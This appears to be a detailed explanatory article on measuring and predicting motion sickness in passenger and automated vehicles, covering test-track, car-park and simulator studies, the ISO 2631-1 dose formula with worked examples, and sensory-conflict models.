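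Every two minutes, or whenever they notice a change, passengers describe what they feel in their own words and rate each sensation as mild, moderate or severe. They also give an overall rating on the Michigan scale. Sensors record the car's acceleration and the passenger's heart rate, sweat, skin temperature, and head and body movements.

In *Motion sickness in passenger vehicles during test track operations*, Jones, Le and colleagues (2019) report results from 52 adults. Sickness ratings were higher with the tablet than without it, on the faster drives, where accelerations were stronger, and among people who had described themselves as more susceptible. The tablet made the clearest difference, according to *Queasy Passengers*, Urbanism Next's summary of the team's white paper. People under 60 (average age 26) got sicker than people over 60 (average age 67). Passengers reported 2,774 sensations,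 or about 53 each, and a single number would have missed most of them.

Every passenger gets the same manoeuvres, so a team could use this drive to compare two vehicles or two versions of the driving software fairly. But few researchers have a test site like Mcity, and a script can't include everything that happens in traffic.

### Replaying a road in a car park

Harmankaya, Brietzke and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Motion Sickness Assessment*, found a way to run such a test in a much smaller space. They recorded a car's accelerations on a 25-minute drive in and around Delft, in the Netherlands, and had an automated car reproduce them in a fenced-off car park of 70 by 175 metres.

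This is possible because a slower car can produce the same sideways acceleration in a tighter bend. At 15 km/h, a bend with a radius of about 6 metres pushes passengers sideways as hard as the earlier 25-metre bend at 30 km/h, and it takes up far less room. However, the slower car has to change direction twice as fast, at about 38 degrees a second instead of 19.

A computer planned the whole route in advance. At every tenth of a second, it calculated nine seconds ahead and chose the steering and the change in acceleration that would best match the recording without leaving the car park. Near the edges, the route matched the recording less closely so that the car could turn back. The path-following system couldn't drive slower than 1 m/s, so the researchers added the most common stops by hand. The road route was up to 14.5 km long and the car-park version no more than 4.5 km, though both took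 about 26 minutes.

The researchers checked how closely the car-park ride matched the road ride using the motion sickness dose value (MSDV), which adds up a ride's acceleration, giving most weight to the frequencies that cause sickness. The car-park dose was about 12% lower than the road dose. Sideways motion matched better than speeding up and braking, because the car had too little room to build up speed.

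Forty-seven people took both rides in the front passenger seat, in random order. They watched sport on a tablet and counted balls that the researchers had edited into the video, which kept their eyes off the road. A beep every minute prompted them to say their MISC score, and the ride ended if they reached 6. Riders' highest scores averaged 2.69 on the road and 2.29 in the car park, a difference that was not statistically significant.

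The match was looser for individual riders. Five people reached 6 on both rides and three felt nothing on either, but the car-park scores explained less than half of the variation in the road scores (R² = 0.45). That is enough to compare two ways of driving across a group, but not to predict whether a particular person will get sick on the road. Some of the mismatch may be day-to-day variation, which the researchers could have estimated by having people take the same ride twice.

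In *Test-track and On-road studies*, Pham Xuan, Brietzke and colleagues from Volkswagen and Delft looked more closely at the same 47 people. Eight of the road rides and six of the car-park rides ended early because of sickness. On the MSAQ, drowsiness, fatigue and irritation scored highest in both places, which the MISC scores alone would not have shown. The team had mistakenly left out the MSAQ item "I felt queasy". Riders trusted the car-park ride less (3.87 out of 5 on average, against 4.34 for the road) and found its motion less natural. Neither difference seems to have noticeably affected how sick they felt.

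Riders watched a video of ice hockey on half the rides and tennis on the other half, because fast-moving pictures might make sickness worse. The average MISC score was almost the same, at 1.43 for hockey and 1.44 for tennis, but nine hockey rides ended early compared with five tennis rides. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, but it shows that a test's result can depend on whether researchers compare average scores or count the people who had to stop.

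### How much sickness does a simulator miss?

A driving simulator is even safer, and it can repeat a ride exactly. In *Does the Testing Environment Matter?*, Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026) reproduced the recorded Delft drive in a moving simulator for 28 other people, with the same videos and stopping rule. They also recalculated the earlier results for comparison and got slightly higher figures.

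| | Road | Car park | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 47 | The same 47 | 28 others |
| What moved them | Car with a human driver | Automated car | Motion platform |
| Average highest MISC | 2.74 | 2.34 | 1.07 |
| Motion sickness dose | – | About 12% below the road | About 90% below the road |

The simulator produced far less sickness because it could not reproduce low-frequency motion. Its actuators can move only 67 centimetres, while the 0.2 Hz wave described earlier moves a rider about 2.5 metres from one end to the other. Simulators can imitate a long acceleration by tilting the cabin, because the inner ear confuses tilt with acceleration, but Papaioannou and Shyrokau kept the tilt too slight for riders to notice.

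Sickness fell by about 60%, much less than the dose. This may be because sickness isn't proportional to the dose, or because some people report mild symptoms after watching a tablet for 25 minutes, whatever the motion. The groups also differed, as the simulator riders were younger (average age 22, compared with 28) and included some highly susceptible people, whom the earlier study had excluded.

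For the first 13 minutes, the simulator scores did not differ significantly from the others. In a ten-minute test, the simulator would therefore have seemed to work as well as the road. Papaioannou and Shyrokau suggest that simulators may be valid up to a certain level of sickness, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed an early difference.

### What can distort the results

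Most of these tests stop at MISC 6, since it would be wrong to make volunteers vomit. Suppose two riders out of ten reach 6 and get out after ten minutes, while the other eight stay at 1. If the researchers leave the two out of the later minutes, the average at the end of the ride is 1, and the test seems to get milder over time. Harmankaya and colleagues carried the last score forward, which would give an average of 2 here. That is better but probably still too low, because the two riders would presumably have got worse. Stopping early also distorts the link between motion and sickness. In the data of Pham Xuan and colleagues, riders who never felt anything had the highest doses, partly because they stayed in the car to the end.

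Expectation is harder to control for. Volunteers know that the test is about sickness, and someone asks them every minute whether they feel sick. *The gut feeling in motion sickness*, a review of how the body produces the symptoms, notes that anxiety and expectation influence how people perceive them. Passengers in the study by Emond and colleagues could smell the fragrance and hear the music, so they knew when they were being treated, and expectation may account for some of the 35% improvement. Kuiper and colleagues avoided this problem in their sled experiment by playing the recorded voice in both conditions. It is easier to avoid in tests of driving software, because passengers can't see which version is running.

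People also get used to sickening motion. If everyone tried the old software on Monday and the new software on Tuesday, the new software would look better even if nothing had changed. Researchers therefore vary the order and leave gaps between rides. De Winkel and colleagues waited at least a week. Harmankaya and colleagues left an average of four days, but a few people came back after only one or two. Kim and colleagues planned up to 13 half-hour rides per person, each on a different day, which gives people many chances to adapt. A random order keeps adaptation from favouring one condition, but adaptation can still make all later rides milder and the differences between conditions harder to see.

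The choice of participants matters at least as much. To get participants who would show symptoms, Kim and colleagues recruited only women, who report more motion sickness on average, and only those with an MSSQ score of 50 or more, compared with a population average of 45.5. Of the 617 people who filled in the questionnaire, 24 took part in the study. Alabi and colleagues accepted only people who had been carsick before. Such choices are reasonable for comparing two kinds of braking, because riders who never feel sick can't show a difference. But the share who get sick in such a group is a poor guide to the share among the public.

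Pham Xuan and colleagues excluded the people least susceptible to motion sickness because they would feel nothing, and the most susceptible because they would drop out. This makes the experiment efficient, but it leaves out the people a self-driving taxi is most likely to make ill. Most participants also came through a university network, and their average age was 29.

Published descriptions of the same sample sometimes disagree. Jones and colleagues describe the 52 Michigan participants as having a wide range of susceptibility, whereas *Sensations Associated with Motion Sickness Response during Passenger Vehicle Operations* (2019) describes them as people who reported being susceptible. For the 47 Delft riders, Harmankaya and colleagues list 29 men and 17 women, while Pham Xuan and colleagues list 17 men and 29 women. One of the two papers presumably swapped the numbers, which matters because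 men and women differ in motion sickness.

Studies of "automated" driving often use a human driver. Several experiments that Diels and colleagues cite used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly drives in place of the software. This lets researchers study how passengers behave when they believe a computer is driving, without needing a working self-driving vehicle. But the sickness they measure comes from that person's braking and steering, which may be smoother or rougher than the software's and may vary between rides.

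The Delft study involved no deception but had a related problem. Regulations required a human driver on the road, while the car drove itself in the car park, so the two rides differed in both place and driver. Either difference could explain the lower trust in the car-park ride. Kim and colleagues compromised on public roads by using professional drivers in a car whose control system followed preset accelerations and decelerations.

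Researchers could also use the replay method to test self-driving vehicles. They could record a vehicle's accelerations in traffic and reproduce them for volunteers in a car park, with an automated car or with robots working the pedals and steering wheel. So far, Harmankaya and colleagues have tried the method on a single route, which humans drove and which made most riders only mildly sick.

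## How is a sickness dose calculated from a vehicle's acceleration?

The motion sickness dose value (MSDV), which Harmankaya and colleagues used to compare their two rides, comes from ISO 2631-1. It requires no volunteers and gives the same result every time, which would make it convenient for testing self-driving vehicles. But its developers wanted to predict how many people would vomit on ships, which move differently from cars.

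### From troopships to an annex

In the Second World War, seasickness made soldiers less fit to fight after a sea crossing. Bos and colleagues trace ISO 2631-1 back to the laboratory studies and sea trials that followed. According to *Moving in a Moving World*, tests on ships, hovercraft and simulators consistently showed that slow up-and-down motion was the main cause of seasickness, and that motion at about 0.16 Hz, or one heave every six seconds, caused the most. Swell moves large ships most strongly around this frequency. The findings went into a British standard in 1987 and into ISO 2631-1 ten years later.

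ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock*, the full text of the 1997 standard, deals mainly with vibration faster than the motion that causes sickness. It covers 0.5 to 80 Hz for health, comfort and perception, but only 0.1 to 0.5 Hz for motion sickness, and its guide to sickness is an annex "for information only". Its predecessor, ISO (1985), set a "severe discomfort boundary" for exposures of 30 minutes, two hours and, tentatively, eight hours. The 1997 edition dropped such boundaries and left others to set limits using its methods, so a vehicle cannot pass or fail the standard itself.

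### From acceleration to a percentage

Engineers first record the acceleration where the vehicle supports the rider's body, for example at the seat. They then apply the frequency weighting, a filter that works rather like the equaliser on a stereo. It leaves motion near 0.2 Hz almost unchanged and turns down anything much slower or faster. Next, they square the filtered acceleration at every instant, add up the squares over the whole trip and take the square root:

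MSDV = √( ∫ a_w(t)² dt )

Here a_w is the filtered acceleration in m/s² and t is the time in seconds, which gives the dose its odd unit, m/s^1.5. Because of the squaring, braking and speeding up both add to the dose, and strong motion adds much more than weak motion. The last step converts the dose into the motion sickness incidence (MSI), the percentage of people expected to vomit:

MSI = K_m × MSDV

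For a mixed group of men and women who are not used to the motion, K_m is 1/3.

Take the 0.2 Hz wave described earlier, this time with acceleration peaking at 1 m/s², and let it last half an hour. The filter multiplies motion at this frequency by almost exactly 1. The root-mean-square (rms) value of a smooth wave, a kind of average strength, is the peak divided by √2, or 0.707 m/s² here. For steady motion, the dose is the rms value times the square root of the time:

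MSDV = 0.707 × √1800 = 30 m/s^1.5

MSI = 30 / 3 = 10%

The formula therefore predicts that one rider in ten would vomit. The table shows how the prediction changes if the wave repeats faster or slower but keeps the same strength and duration. The first and last rows are outside the range for which the standard offers guidance, though the filter still gives a value there.

| Frequency | One cycle takes | Filter multiplies by about | MSDV after 30 minutes | MSI |
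|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 33 s | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 Hz | 10 s | 0.70 | 21 | 7% |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 s | 0.99 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 s | 0.38 | 12 | 4% |
| 0.8 Hz | 1.25 s | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.5% |

All these figures use a constant, K_m, derived from vertical motion. Donohew and Griffin suggested multiplying it by √2 for horizontal acceleration, which would raise the 10% to about 14%. They also warned, as Diels and colleagues point out, that this correction was based on only a few laboratory studies and needed further validation.

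A prediction of 10 or 14% seems high for half an hour in a car. One reason is that the wave in the example continues without a break for 360 cycles, while the Michigan test drive had about 100 braking events and turns in 20 minutes. Another is that people in cars can usually ask the driver to slow down or stop before they vomit, as Bos and colleagues note in *Beyond Seasickness*, whereas passengers on a ship cannot.

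Doubling the acceleration doubles the dose, but doubling the time multiplies it only by about 1.4. A ride with half the acceleration therefore takes four times as long to reach the same dose. The 1985 standard used the same rule, so its two-hour boundary was half the acceleration of its 30-minute boundary.

### What one hard stop adds

Suppose that, after the half hour of gentle waves, the car makes an emergency stop from 65 km/h, braking at 6 m/s² for three seconds. The stop adds 6² × 3 = 108 to the sum of squares, raising it from 900 to 1008. The dose rises from 30 to √1008, or about 32, and the predicted share of people who vomit rises from 10% to 10.6%. This is an upper estimate, because it counts all of the braking, and the filter would remove a good deal of it. Doubling the dose would take at least 25 such stops.

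This may be about right for predicting sickness, because sickness builds up over many movements, but it makes the dose a poor check on harsh braking. The stop would make a bigger difference on a very smooth ride, where it could raise a dose of 5 to about 11.5. But four and a half minutes of the gentle wave would have the same effect, so someone who saw only the total couldn't tell which had happened.

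ISO also notes that rms methods underestimate the effects of vibration with high peaks, particularly on health, and describes additional measures for motion whose peak is more than nine times its rms value. In the example, the peak is 6 m/s² and the rms value is about 0.75 m/s², a ratio of 8, so the additional measures would not apply even to this violent stop. The standard does not cover extreme single shocks, such as those in crashes.

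### Does slow motion count for too little?

Horizontal motion seems to cause sickness in roughly the same pattern as a ship's vertical motion. *A motion sickness maximum around the 0.2 Hz frequency range* describes a test in which twelve people very susceptible to motion sickness moved back and forth at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz, in sessions a week apart, always with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s². Sickness was worst at around 0.2 Hz. The test used too few frequencies to show how steeply sensitivity falls on either side.

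That slope matters in cars because much of their motion is below 0.1 Hz. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* includes measurements from an hour's drive, much of it in town. Longitudinal acceleration was strongest between 0.01 and 0.04 Hz, or one cycle every 25 to 100 seconds, and lateral acceleration between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. The ISO filter removes most of this motion, which is appropriate if such slow changes in speed and direction are harmless.

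Donohew and Griffin (2004) concluded that the ISO filter gives too little weight to slow side-to-side motion. They moved people from side to side at frequencies from 0.0315 to 0.2 Hz. Because the top speed was 1 m/s each time, peak acceleration rose with frequency, from 0.2 to 1.3 m/s². Sickness rose as well, but the stronger acceleration seemed enough to explain it. They therefore proposed giving acceleration the same weight at every frequency in this range. At 0.03 Hz, that weight would be about twenty times the ISO filter's.

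In *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness*, Bos, Souman and colleagues (2024) trust their own data more, because Donohew and Griffin used weaker accelerations and produced much less sickness. The reasoning behind the flat curve also assumes, questionably, that sickness is proportional to acceleration. If the first 0.2 m/s² causes more sickness than the next 0.2 m/s², weak motion causes more sickness per unit of acceleration than strong motion. The slowest motion in the experiment was also the weakest, so a flat curve could hide a real drop in sensitivity to slow motion.

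### The TNO experiments

Bos and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the peak acceleration at 2 m/s² for every frequency. Their results come from the laboratory part of the TNO project on horizontal motion mentioned earlier, which five car manufacturers and suppliers supported. Such tests need a lot of space because at 0.06 Hz, a peak of 2 m/s² carries the rider about 28 metres from one end of the motion to the other. The researchers used a sled on a 45-metre track for longitudinal and lateral motion. Their simulator for vertical motion had only 2 metres of travel, so they couldn't test frequencies below 0.24 Hz.

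Each trial lasted 20 minutes, or until the rider reached 7 on the MISC. The researchers count 96 participants and about 250 trials, but 14 people took part in more than one of the three experiments, so there were closer to 80 different people. Frequencies ranged from 0.06 to 3.2 Hz for longitudinal motion and up to 0.8 Hz for lateral motion.

The researchers estimated how likely a rider was to exceed each MISC level at each frequency, then fitted an ISO-type filter to the results. The new curve peaks at 0.23 Hz, and the ISO curve at 0.17 Hz. The two curves are fairly similar below the peak, which is evidence against Donohew and Griffin's flat weighting. The new curve is clearly higher above the peak. Even motion above 1 Hz, which is almost harmless according to the standard, gave people mild symptoms.

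Bos and colleagues conclude that the ISO weighting leads to "a gross underestimation of the problem". The two curves alone don't establish this, because both are scaled to peak at 1. They show that the ISO filter gives too little weight to faster motion compared with motion at 0.2 Hz, but not how many more people feel ill overall. The stronger reason to expect an underestimate is that the standard counts only vomiting.

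The team has since published a fuller analysis covering 107 people and peak accelerations from 0.5 to 4 m/s². It confirms that sickness is generally worst at around 0.2 Hz and that motion above 1 Hz can cause symptoms. It also weakens the case for a single, simple curve in several ways.

Lateral motion at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 Hz had about the same effect, although the ISO filter reduces motion at 0.8 Hz to about a twentieth. The difference from longitudinal motion was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out people who had taken part in more than one experiment. These people may have got used to the motion, or too few participants may have remained to detect a real difference.

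The peak at 0.2 Hz was also sharper for nausea than for milder symptoms. A filter that predicts vomiting well may therefore be too narrow to predict whether someone can read comfortably.

Sickness grew less than proportionally with acceleration. Going from 1 to 2 m/s² made people worse by about as much as going from 2 to 4 m/s². In the ISO formula, by contrast, doubling the acceleration doubles the predicted sickness, so the formula may exaggerate the effect of strong motion. This may help explain why the dose fell more than the sickness did in the Delft simulator. The less-than-proportional growth also undermines the assumption behind Donohew and Griffin's flat curve.

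The choice of filter can change which of two rides gets the lower dose. In the table above, the 0.1 Hz wave gets almost twice the dose of the 0.4 Hz wave, but the TNO participants gave their highest sickness ratings at 0.2 and 0.4 Hz. If one version of the driving software produced mostly the 0.1 Hz wave and another mostly the 0.4 Hz wave, the second would get the lower ISO dose, although riders might well prefer the first.

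None of these experiments covers the slowest motion in the real drive. A test at 0.02 Hz with a peak acceleration of 2 m/s² would need about 250 metres of track. Researchers could run this test with a car on a straight road, but keeping out every other motion would be harder.

An average sensitivity curve may not describe any particular rider. In *Individual motion perception parameters and motion sickness frequency sensitivity in fore-aft motion*, average sensitivity was the same from 0.15 to 0.5 Hz, but some participants were most sensitive to the lower frequencies, some to the middle of the range and some to the higher frequencies. Part of this variation could be noise, since sickness ratings differ from day to day. If the differences are real, filtering out motion at 0.2 Hz will help some passengers much more than others.

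### Combining three directions

A car moves along its length, sideways and up and down, so engineers need a way to combine three doses. Bos and colleagues propose calculating each one with the same filter and then combining them:

MSDV_3D = √( c_x × MSDV_x² + c_y × MSDV_y² + MSDV_z² )

Here x is the longitudinal direction, y the lateral and z the vertical. The coefficients c_x and c_y express how sickening longitudinal and lateral motion are relative to vertical motion. As of 2024, the team had not published values for them.

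Suppose a trip produces doses of 20 from braking and speeding up, 15 from cornering and 2 from bumps. If all directions are equally sickening, both coefficients are 1 and the total is about 25. Bumps add almost nothing because squaring shrinks small doses relative to large ones. If horizontal motion is √2 times as sickening, as Donohew and Griffin suggested, the total is about 35 and the predicted share of people who vomit rises from 8% to 12%.

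The coefficients have to be 2 rather than √2 to give that result, because they multiply the squares of the doses. Bos and colleagues describe them as the ratio between sickness in one direction and another, and an engineer who took this literally would enter 1.41 and get a total of about 30. It is therefore worth checking which values were used before comparing published three-axis doses.

The evidence on the right values is mixed. In the older experiments, longitudinal motion was more sickening than vertical motion, which suggests that c_x is greater than 1. The fuller TNO analysis found no significant difference between longitudinal and vertical motion, and little difference between longitudinal and lateral motion after removing people who had been in several experiments. Based on the TNO analysis, 1 would be a reasonable first guess for both coefficients.

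The formula leaves out rotation, although cars lean in bends and dip when they brake. This may not matter much if the lean always goes with the sideways acceleration, because measuring one then partly captures the other. But the timing of the lean can also affect sickness, and the acceleration dose doesn't capture that. Diels and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who rolled and moved sideways at the same time got less sick when the roll lagged slightly behind. They add that four-wheel steering changes how a car's rotation relates to its acceleration, so a formula that works for ordinary cars might do worse for cars that have it.

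### What the dose leaves out

The formula has no term for what the rider can see, so a passenger who reads and one who watches the road get the same dose. Neither the people in the studies behind the formula nor those in the TNO experiments could see outside. The formula also leaves out how predictable the motion is, so the dose can't reflect the benefit of a warning like the one in Kuiper and colleagues' sled experiment.

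The dose never falls, because every squared acceleration is zero or positive, so it stays the same during a break. Two 15-minute drives with an hour's rest between them give the same dose as one 30-minute drive, even though many sufferers say they recover within half an hour. The order of events doesn't affect the dose either. A trip that begins in heavy traffic and ends on a smooth motorway gets the same dose as the reverse trip, but passengers on the reverse trip are more likely to arrive feeling sick.

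On a long enough trip, the formula gives an incidence above 100%. For example, a wave at 0.2 Hz with a peak of 3 m/s² gives 104% after six hours. The standard avoids this by limiting its predictions to exposures of about 20 minutes to six hours and to incidences of up to about 70%. Diels and colleagues find the upper limits acceptable for cars but question the 20-minute minimum. Many city trips are shorter than that, and the susceptible passengers in Stuttgart felt sick after about nine minutes on average.

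K_m describes a whole population, so the formula cannot predict how sick an individual will feel. In the fuller TNO analysis, the motion and the participants' recorded characteristics, such as age and susceptibility score, accounted for about 54% of the variation on the model's underlying sickness scale. Allowing for other differences between individuals raised this to 96%. A taxi company could adjust K_m for a group of passengers it knew to be unusually susceptible, but would first have to measure how sick they get.

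Diels and colleagues still recommend building on the ISO method because it makes few assumptions about how the brain works and has been widely used for years. Models that simulate the sense of balance need more assumptions and have been tested in only a few conditions. If two vehicles are compared on the same route, with passengers doing the same things, many of the factors missing from the ISO method would affect both alike. A dose of 30 for one vehicle and 20 for the other is therefore fair evidence that the second moves in a less sickening way, at least if their motion has similar frequencies. It is not fair evidence that 10% of passengers would vomit in the first and 7% in the second.

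### The revision under way

ISO began revising the standard in April 2023 and issued a draft in March 2026. The scope of the draft, *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2026), still limits motion sickness to 0.1 to 0.5 Hz and leaves the guidance on it to an informative annex. This range excludes the slower motion that is strongest in real driving and the motion above 1 Hz that gave the TNO participants symptoms. Voting on the draft closed on 6 June 2026, when ISO still listed the 1997 edition, with a 2010 amendment, as the published standard.

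In *Beyond Seasickness* (2022), Bos, Diels and Souman call for a separate standard on motion sickness that would cover ships, cars and virtual reality, include milder symptoms and take account of vision.

Car engineers can use the existing filter in comfort tests. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), which sets general conditions for testing ride comfort in passenger cars, lists motion sickness as one use of the ISO 2631 weightings. But its test methods measure how the car responds to bumps and uneven roads. To calculate a useful sickness dose for a self-driving vehicle, engineers would also have to record how its software brakes, accelerates and corners in traffic.

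## Can models of the sense of balance predict sickness better?

Unlike the motion sickness dose, models of the sense of balance can reproduce the effects of vision and rest, because they calculate the sensory conflict itself. They also predict a rider's sickness on the next journey fairly well if researchers have already recorded how that person gets sick, but they are much less reliable for a rider nobody has tested.

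### From head motion to a percentage

Most of this work builds on the subjective vertical conflict (SVC) model, the mathematical form of the felt-vertical theory. Bos and Bles published the first version in 1998, which covered only up-and-down motion. *Validating models of sensory conflict and perception for motion sickness prediction* (Irmak, Pool and colleagues, 2023) sets out the equations, given here in slightly simplified notation.

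The model starts with the motion of the rider's head and simulates what the inner ear would signal. To separate gravity from acceleration, which the otoliths register together, the model averages the combined force over several seconds, since gravity stays constant while braking and cornering come and go. It also turns its estimate of the vertical whenever the semicircular canals signal a rotation:

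dv/dt = (f − v)/τ − ω × v

Here v is the sensed vertical and f is the combined force per kilogram, both in m/s². The symbol ω is the rotation signal from the canals, in radians per second, and τ is the averaging time, usually 5 seconds. The cross is the vector product, which turns v as the head turns.

A second copy of the equation represents the brain's expectations, marked with hats:

dv̂/dt = (f̂ − v̂)/τ − ω̂ × v̂

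This copy has no direct access to the motion. It corrects itself using the differences between the sensed and expected signals, so it always lags a little behind. The conflict c is the size of the gap between the two verticals:

c = |v − v̂|

The last two steps turn the conflict into a percentage of people who vomit:

h = (c/b)ⁿ / (1 + (c/b)ⁿ)

MSI = P × h / (μs + 1)²

The constant b is the conflict at which h reaches one half, and n sets how steeply h rises. The symbol s represents a rate of change, and dividing by (μs + 1)² means smoothing h twice with a time constant μ, typically 12 minutes. Since h can't exceed 1, the prediction can't exceed P, the highest possible percentage, whereas the ISO formula can give more than 100%.

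### Little change for simple braking

For motion in a straight line without rotation, Irmak and colleagues reduce the model to a single ratio between conflict and acceleration:

c/f = s / (τs² + (1 + K_a τ)s + K_g)

K_g and K_a set how strongly the internal copy corrects its estimates of the vertical and of acceleration, respectively. The ratio of conflict to acceleration is largest at a frequency of √(K_g/τ)/2π. With the usual values (τ = 5, K_g = 5, K_a = 1), that is 0.16 Hz, the frequency that caused the most seasickness. The ratio there is one sixth, so an acceleration wave peaking at 2 m/s² produces a conflict peaking at 0.33 m/s². The internal copy tracks slower motion, and the averaging removes most of any faster motion.

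The table compares this ratio with the ISO filter. The last column shows the ratio after conversion to h, assuming small conflicts and n = 2. Both model columns are scaled to peak at 1.

| Frequency | ISO filter | SVC conflict | SVC after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 Hz | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 Hz | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 Hz | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 Hz | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

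The ISO filter and the converted SVC model are very similar, but this isn't independent confirmation of either, because modellers tuned the SVC parameters to the same kind of data, vomiting during vertical motion. For plain braking and accelerating, the model therefore adds little to the dose. Like the dose, it probably tends to underrate the faster motion that gave the TNO participants symptoms.

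### Adding rotation and vision

Cars also turn, lean and dip, and passengers look at different things. In 2007, Kamiji, Wada and colleagues extended the model to movement and rotation in all three dimensions. In 2020, Wada and colleagues added the rotation that the eyes see. A passenger looking out of the car sees the world turn at the rate the canals sense, but one looking at a tablet sees no rotation. This pulls the expected rotation ω̂ towards zero, so the expected vertical drifts away from the sensed one and the conflict grows.

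In *Motion Sickness Modeling with Visual Vertical Estimation* (2022), Liu, Inoue and Wada extended the model by adding a visual vertical, which a computer estimates from video images. The follow-up, *Subjective Vertical Conflict Model with Visual Vertical* (2023), notes that they had checked the video method only in a wide outdoor setting, which is not much like a car cabin. Another extension, Wada's *Computational Model of Motion Sickness* (2020), accounts for motion patterns that a passenger has learned to predict.

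*Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness* (Irmak, Pool and Happee, 2020) shows why vision matters. In its slalom experiment, 18 people rode in a car that swerved from side to side at 25 km/h, with sideways acceleration peaking at about 4 m/s² every five seconds. Each person rode once with a normal view and once with cardboard over the windows. The average MISC score was 2.3 with the view and 4.2 without it. The car's sideways acceleration was practically the same in both conditions, so the dose would have built up at the same rate. The total dose would have been lower without the view, because more of those rides ended early.

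Kotian, Irmak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of vision in sensory integration models*, ran recorded head motion from this slalom through nine model variants. The SVC model with visual rotation correctly produced more conflict when riders could see only the cabin. Adding the visual vertical did not convincingly improve the results. The study tested only whether the models ranked the viewing conditions correctly, not whether they predicted how ill riders would feel in each.

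None of the nine variants matched all the experiments. The SVC model predicts no sickness from pure rotation about a vertical axis, but in an experiment that Kotian and colleagues cite, 9 of 12 upright volunteers developed symptoms while watching a scene rotate that way. The multi-sensory observer model best reproduced how people felt their bodies moving, but it predicted sickness poorly. In 2023, Irmak and colleagues similarly found that parameters tuned to people's sense of motion failed to predict their sickness accurately. These results make it doubtful that the equations describe what the brain does, though engineers may still find them useful.

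### Recovery and heightened sensitivity

The 12-minute smoothing in the SVC model is too slow to follow a rider who feels better after a few minutes' rest. Nor can it explain why people who have just recovered get sick faster the next time. Charles Oman's accumulation model, published in 1990, handles both by splitting the build-up of sickness into a fast path and a slow path. In the version used by Irmak, Kotian and colleagues (2022), in *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness*, it works like this:

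- The slow path S is the conflict c, smoothed over a long time T₂.
- The fast path F is K × S × c, smoothed over a short time T₁, where K is a constant.
- The sickness score is (F + S)ᵖ.

Because S multiplies the conflict in the fast path, a rider with a high S reacts strongly to any new motion. Irmak and colleagues moved 17 blindfolded people backwards and forwards for up to an hour, let them rest for ten minutes and then moved them again. The average time constants were 66 seconds for the fast path and 502 seconds for the slow one. If both paths had levelled off before the rest, ten minutes later the fast path would be at about 0.1% of its earlier value and the slow path at about two thirds. The rider would feel much better but would get sick again more easily.

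In the slalom experiments, thirteen people rode in a real car until they were quite sick or the time was up, rested until their sickness score fell to 2, and rode again. Their scores rose by about 0.4 points a minute on the first ride and 1.0 on the second. By contrast, each extra minute of the same slalom adds less to the ISO dose than the minute before.

Oman set the exponent p to 2, so with steady motion, doubling the conflict could multiply the sickness score by as much as 16. Irmak and colleagues found that 0.4 fitted far better, which limits the increase to a factor of about 1.7.

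### Two numbers for each rider

Kotian, Pool and Happee (2025) joined the two models in *Personalizing motion sickness models*. They calculated the conflict the same way for everyone, using the SVC model with visual rotation, and then used a version of Oman's model to turn it into a MISC score for each person. This version of Oman's model has five parameters, but they fitted only two to each rider. The gain K₁ sets how strongly the rider reacts, and the time constant T₁ sets how quickly. They tied the slow path's gain and time constant to these (K₂ = 5K₁ and T₂ = 7T₁) and fixed p at 0.4.

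The data came from 16 people in the slalom, 24 who rode in both a car and a simulator, and 20 who did three tasks while being driven. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) in MISC points for the last two groups.

| How the model got its parameters | Error |
|---|---|
| Same parameters for everyone in a dataset | 2.06 |
| Two personal parameters, fitted to all of a rider's conditions together | 1.54 |
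| Two personal parameters, fitted to each condition separately | 1.0 |
| Parameters from one condition, applied to the rider's other conditions | 2.6 |

Personal parameters reduced the error by a quarter, from 2.06 to 1.54. In the slalom they reduced it by about 40%, from 1.94 to 1.13, which matches the "factor of 1.7" in the paper's abstract. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the personal model's advantage, because it was fitted to the same ratings it was tested on, while the group model used a typical K₁ and a T₁ of 60 seconds taken from Oman rather than the pair of values that would have fitted the group best.

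The last row matters most for a self-driving vehicle. Parameters learned from a person in one condition predicted that person's sickness in other conditions worse than the group-average model did. A vehicle that had learned how a passenger reacts while listening to a podcast could badly mispredict their sickness once they started watching a film. The model also fitted some riders poorly, especially those who got very sick without an outside view but felt fine with one.

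Kotian and colleagues suggest that their model could be used instead of the MSDV. But they don't calculate the MSDV for these rides or convert it into MISC scores, so their results don't show how much accuracy an engineer would gain by switching.

### Predicting a ride that hasn't happened yet

In a stricter test from the slalom study, Irmak and colleagues fitted Oman's model to each person's second session and used it to predict the third, at least a few days later. The average error was 23%, compared with 47% when they used another rider's parameters. People's reactions are therefore fairly repeatable, and knowing a rider's history improves predictions a lot. But both sessions used the same slalom and covered windows. The researchers also fed the car's sideways acceleration directly into Oman's model, without a balance model, so the result supports personal calibration more than it supports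 the SVC equations.

Some riders' sickness is harder to predict than others', even with a personal history. In the 2022 experiment, prediction accuracy depended on whether a person's sickness levelled off or kept accelerating. A vehicle would most need to detect the accelerating cases early.

For people with no history, researchers can predict how sickness will vary across a group. Kotian and colleagues turned their fitted parameters into a statistical distribution, drew 1,000 simulated riders from it and predicted their sickness on the Delft road and car-park rides, which they had not used for fitting. The predicted median differed from that of the 47 real riders by 0.65 points on the road and 0.29 in the car park. These errors are much smaller than 1.54, but a median is much easier to predict than one person's sickness, and most of these riders barely got sick. Guessing 1 throughout would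 give an error of only 0.58 on a curve that rises evenly from 0 to 2. The model also underestimated how much the riders differed from one another.

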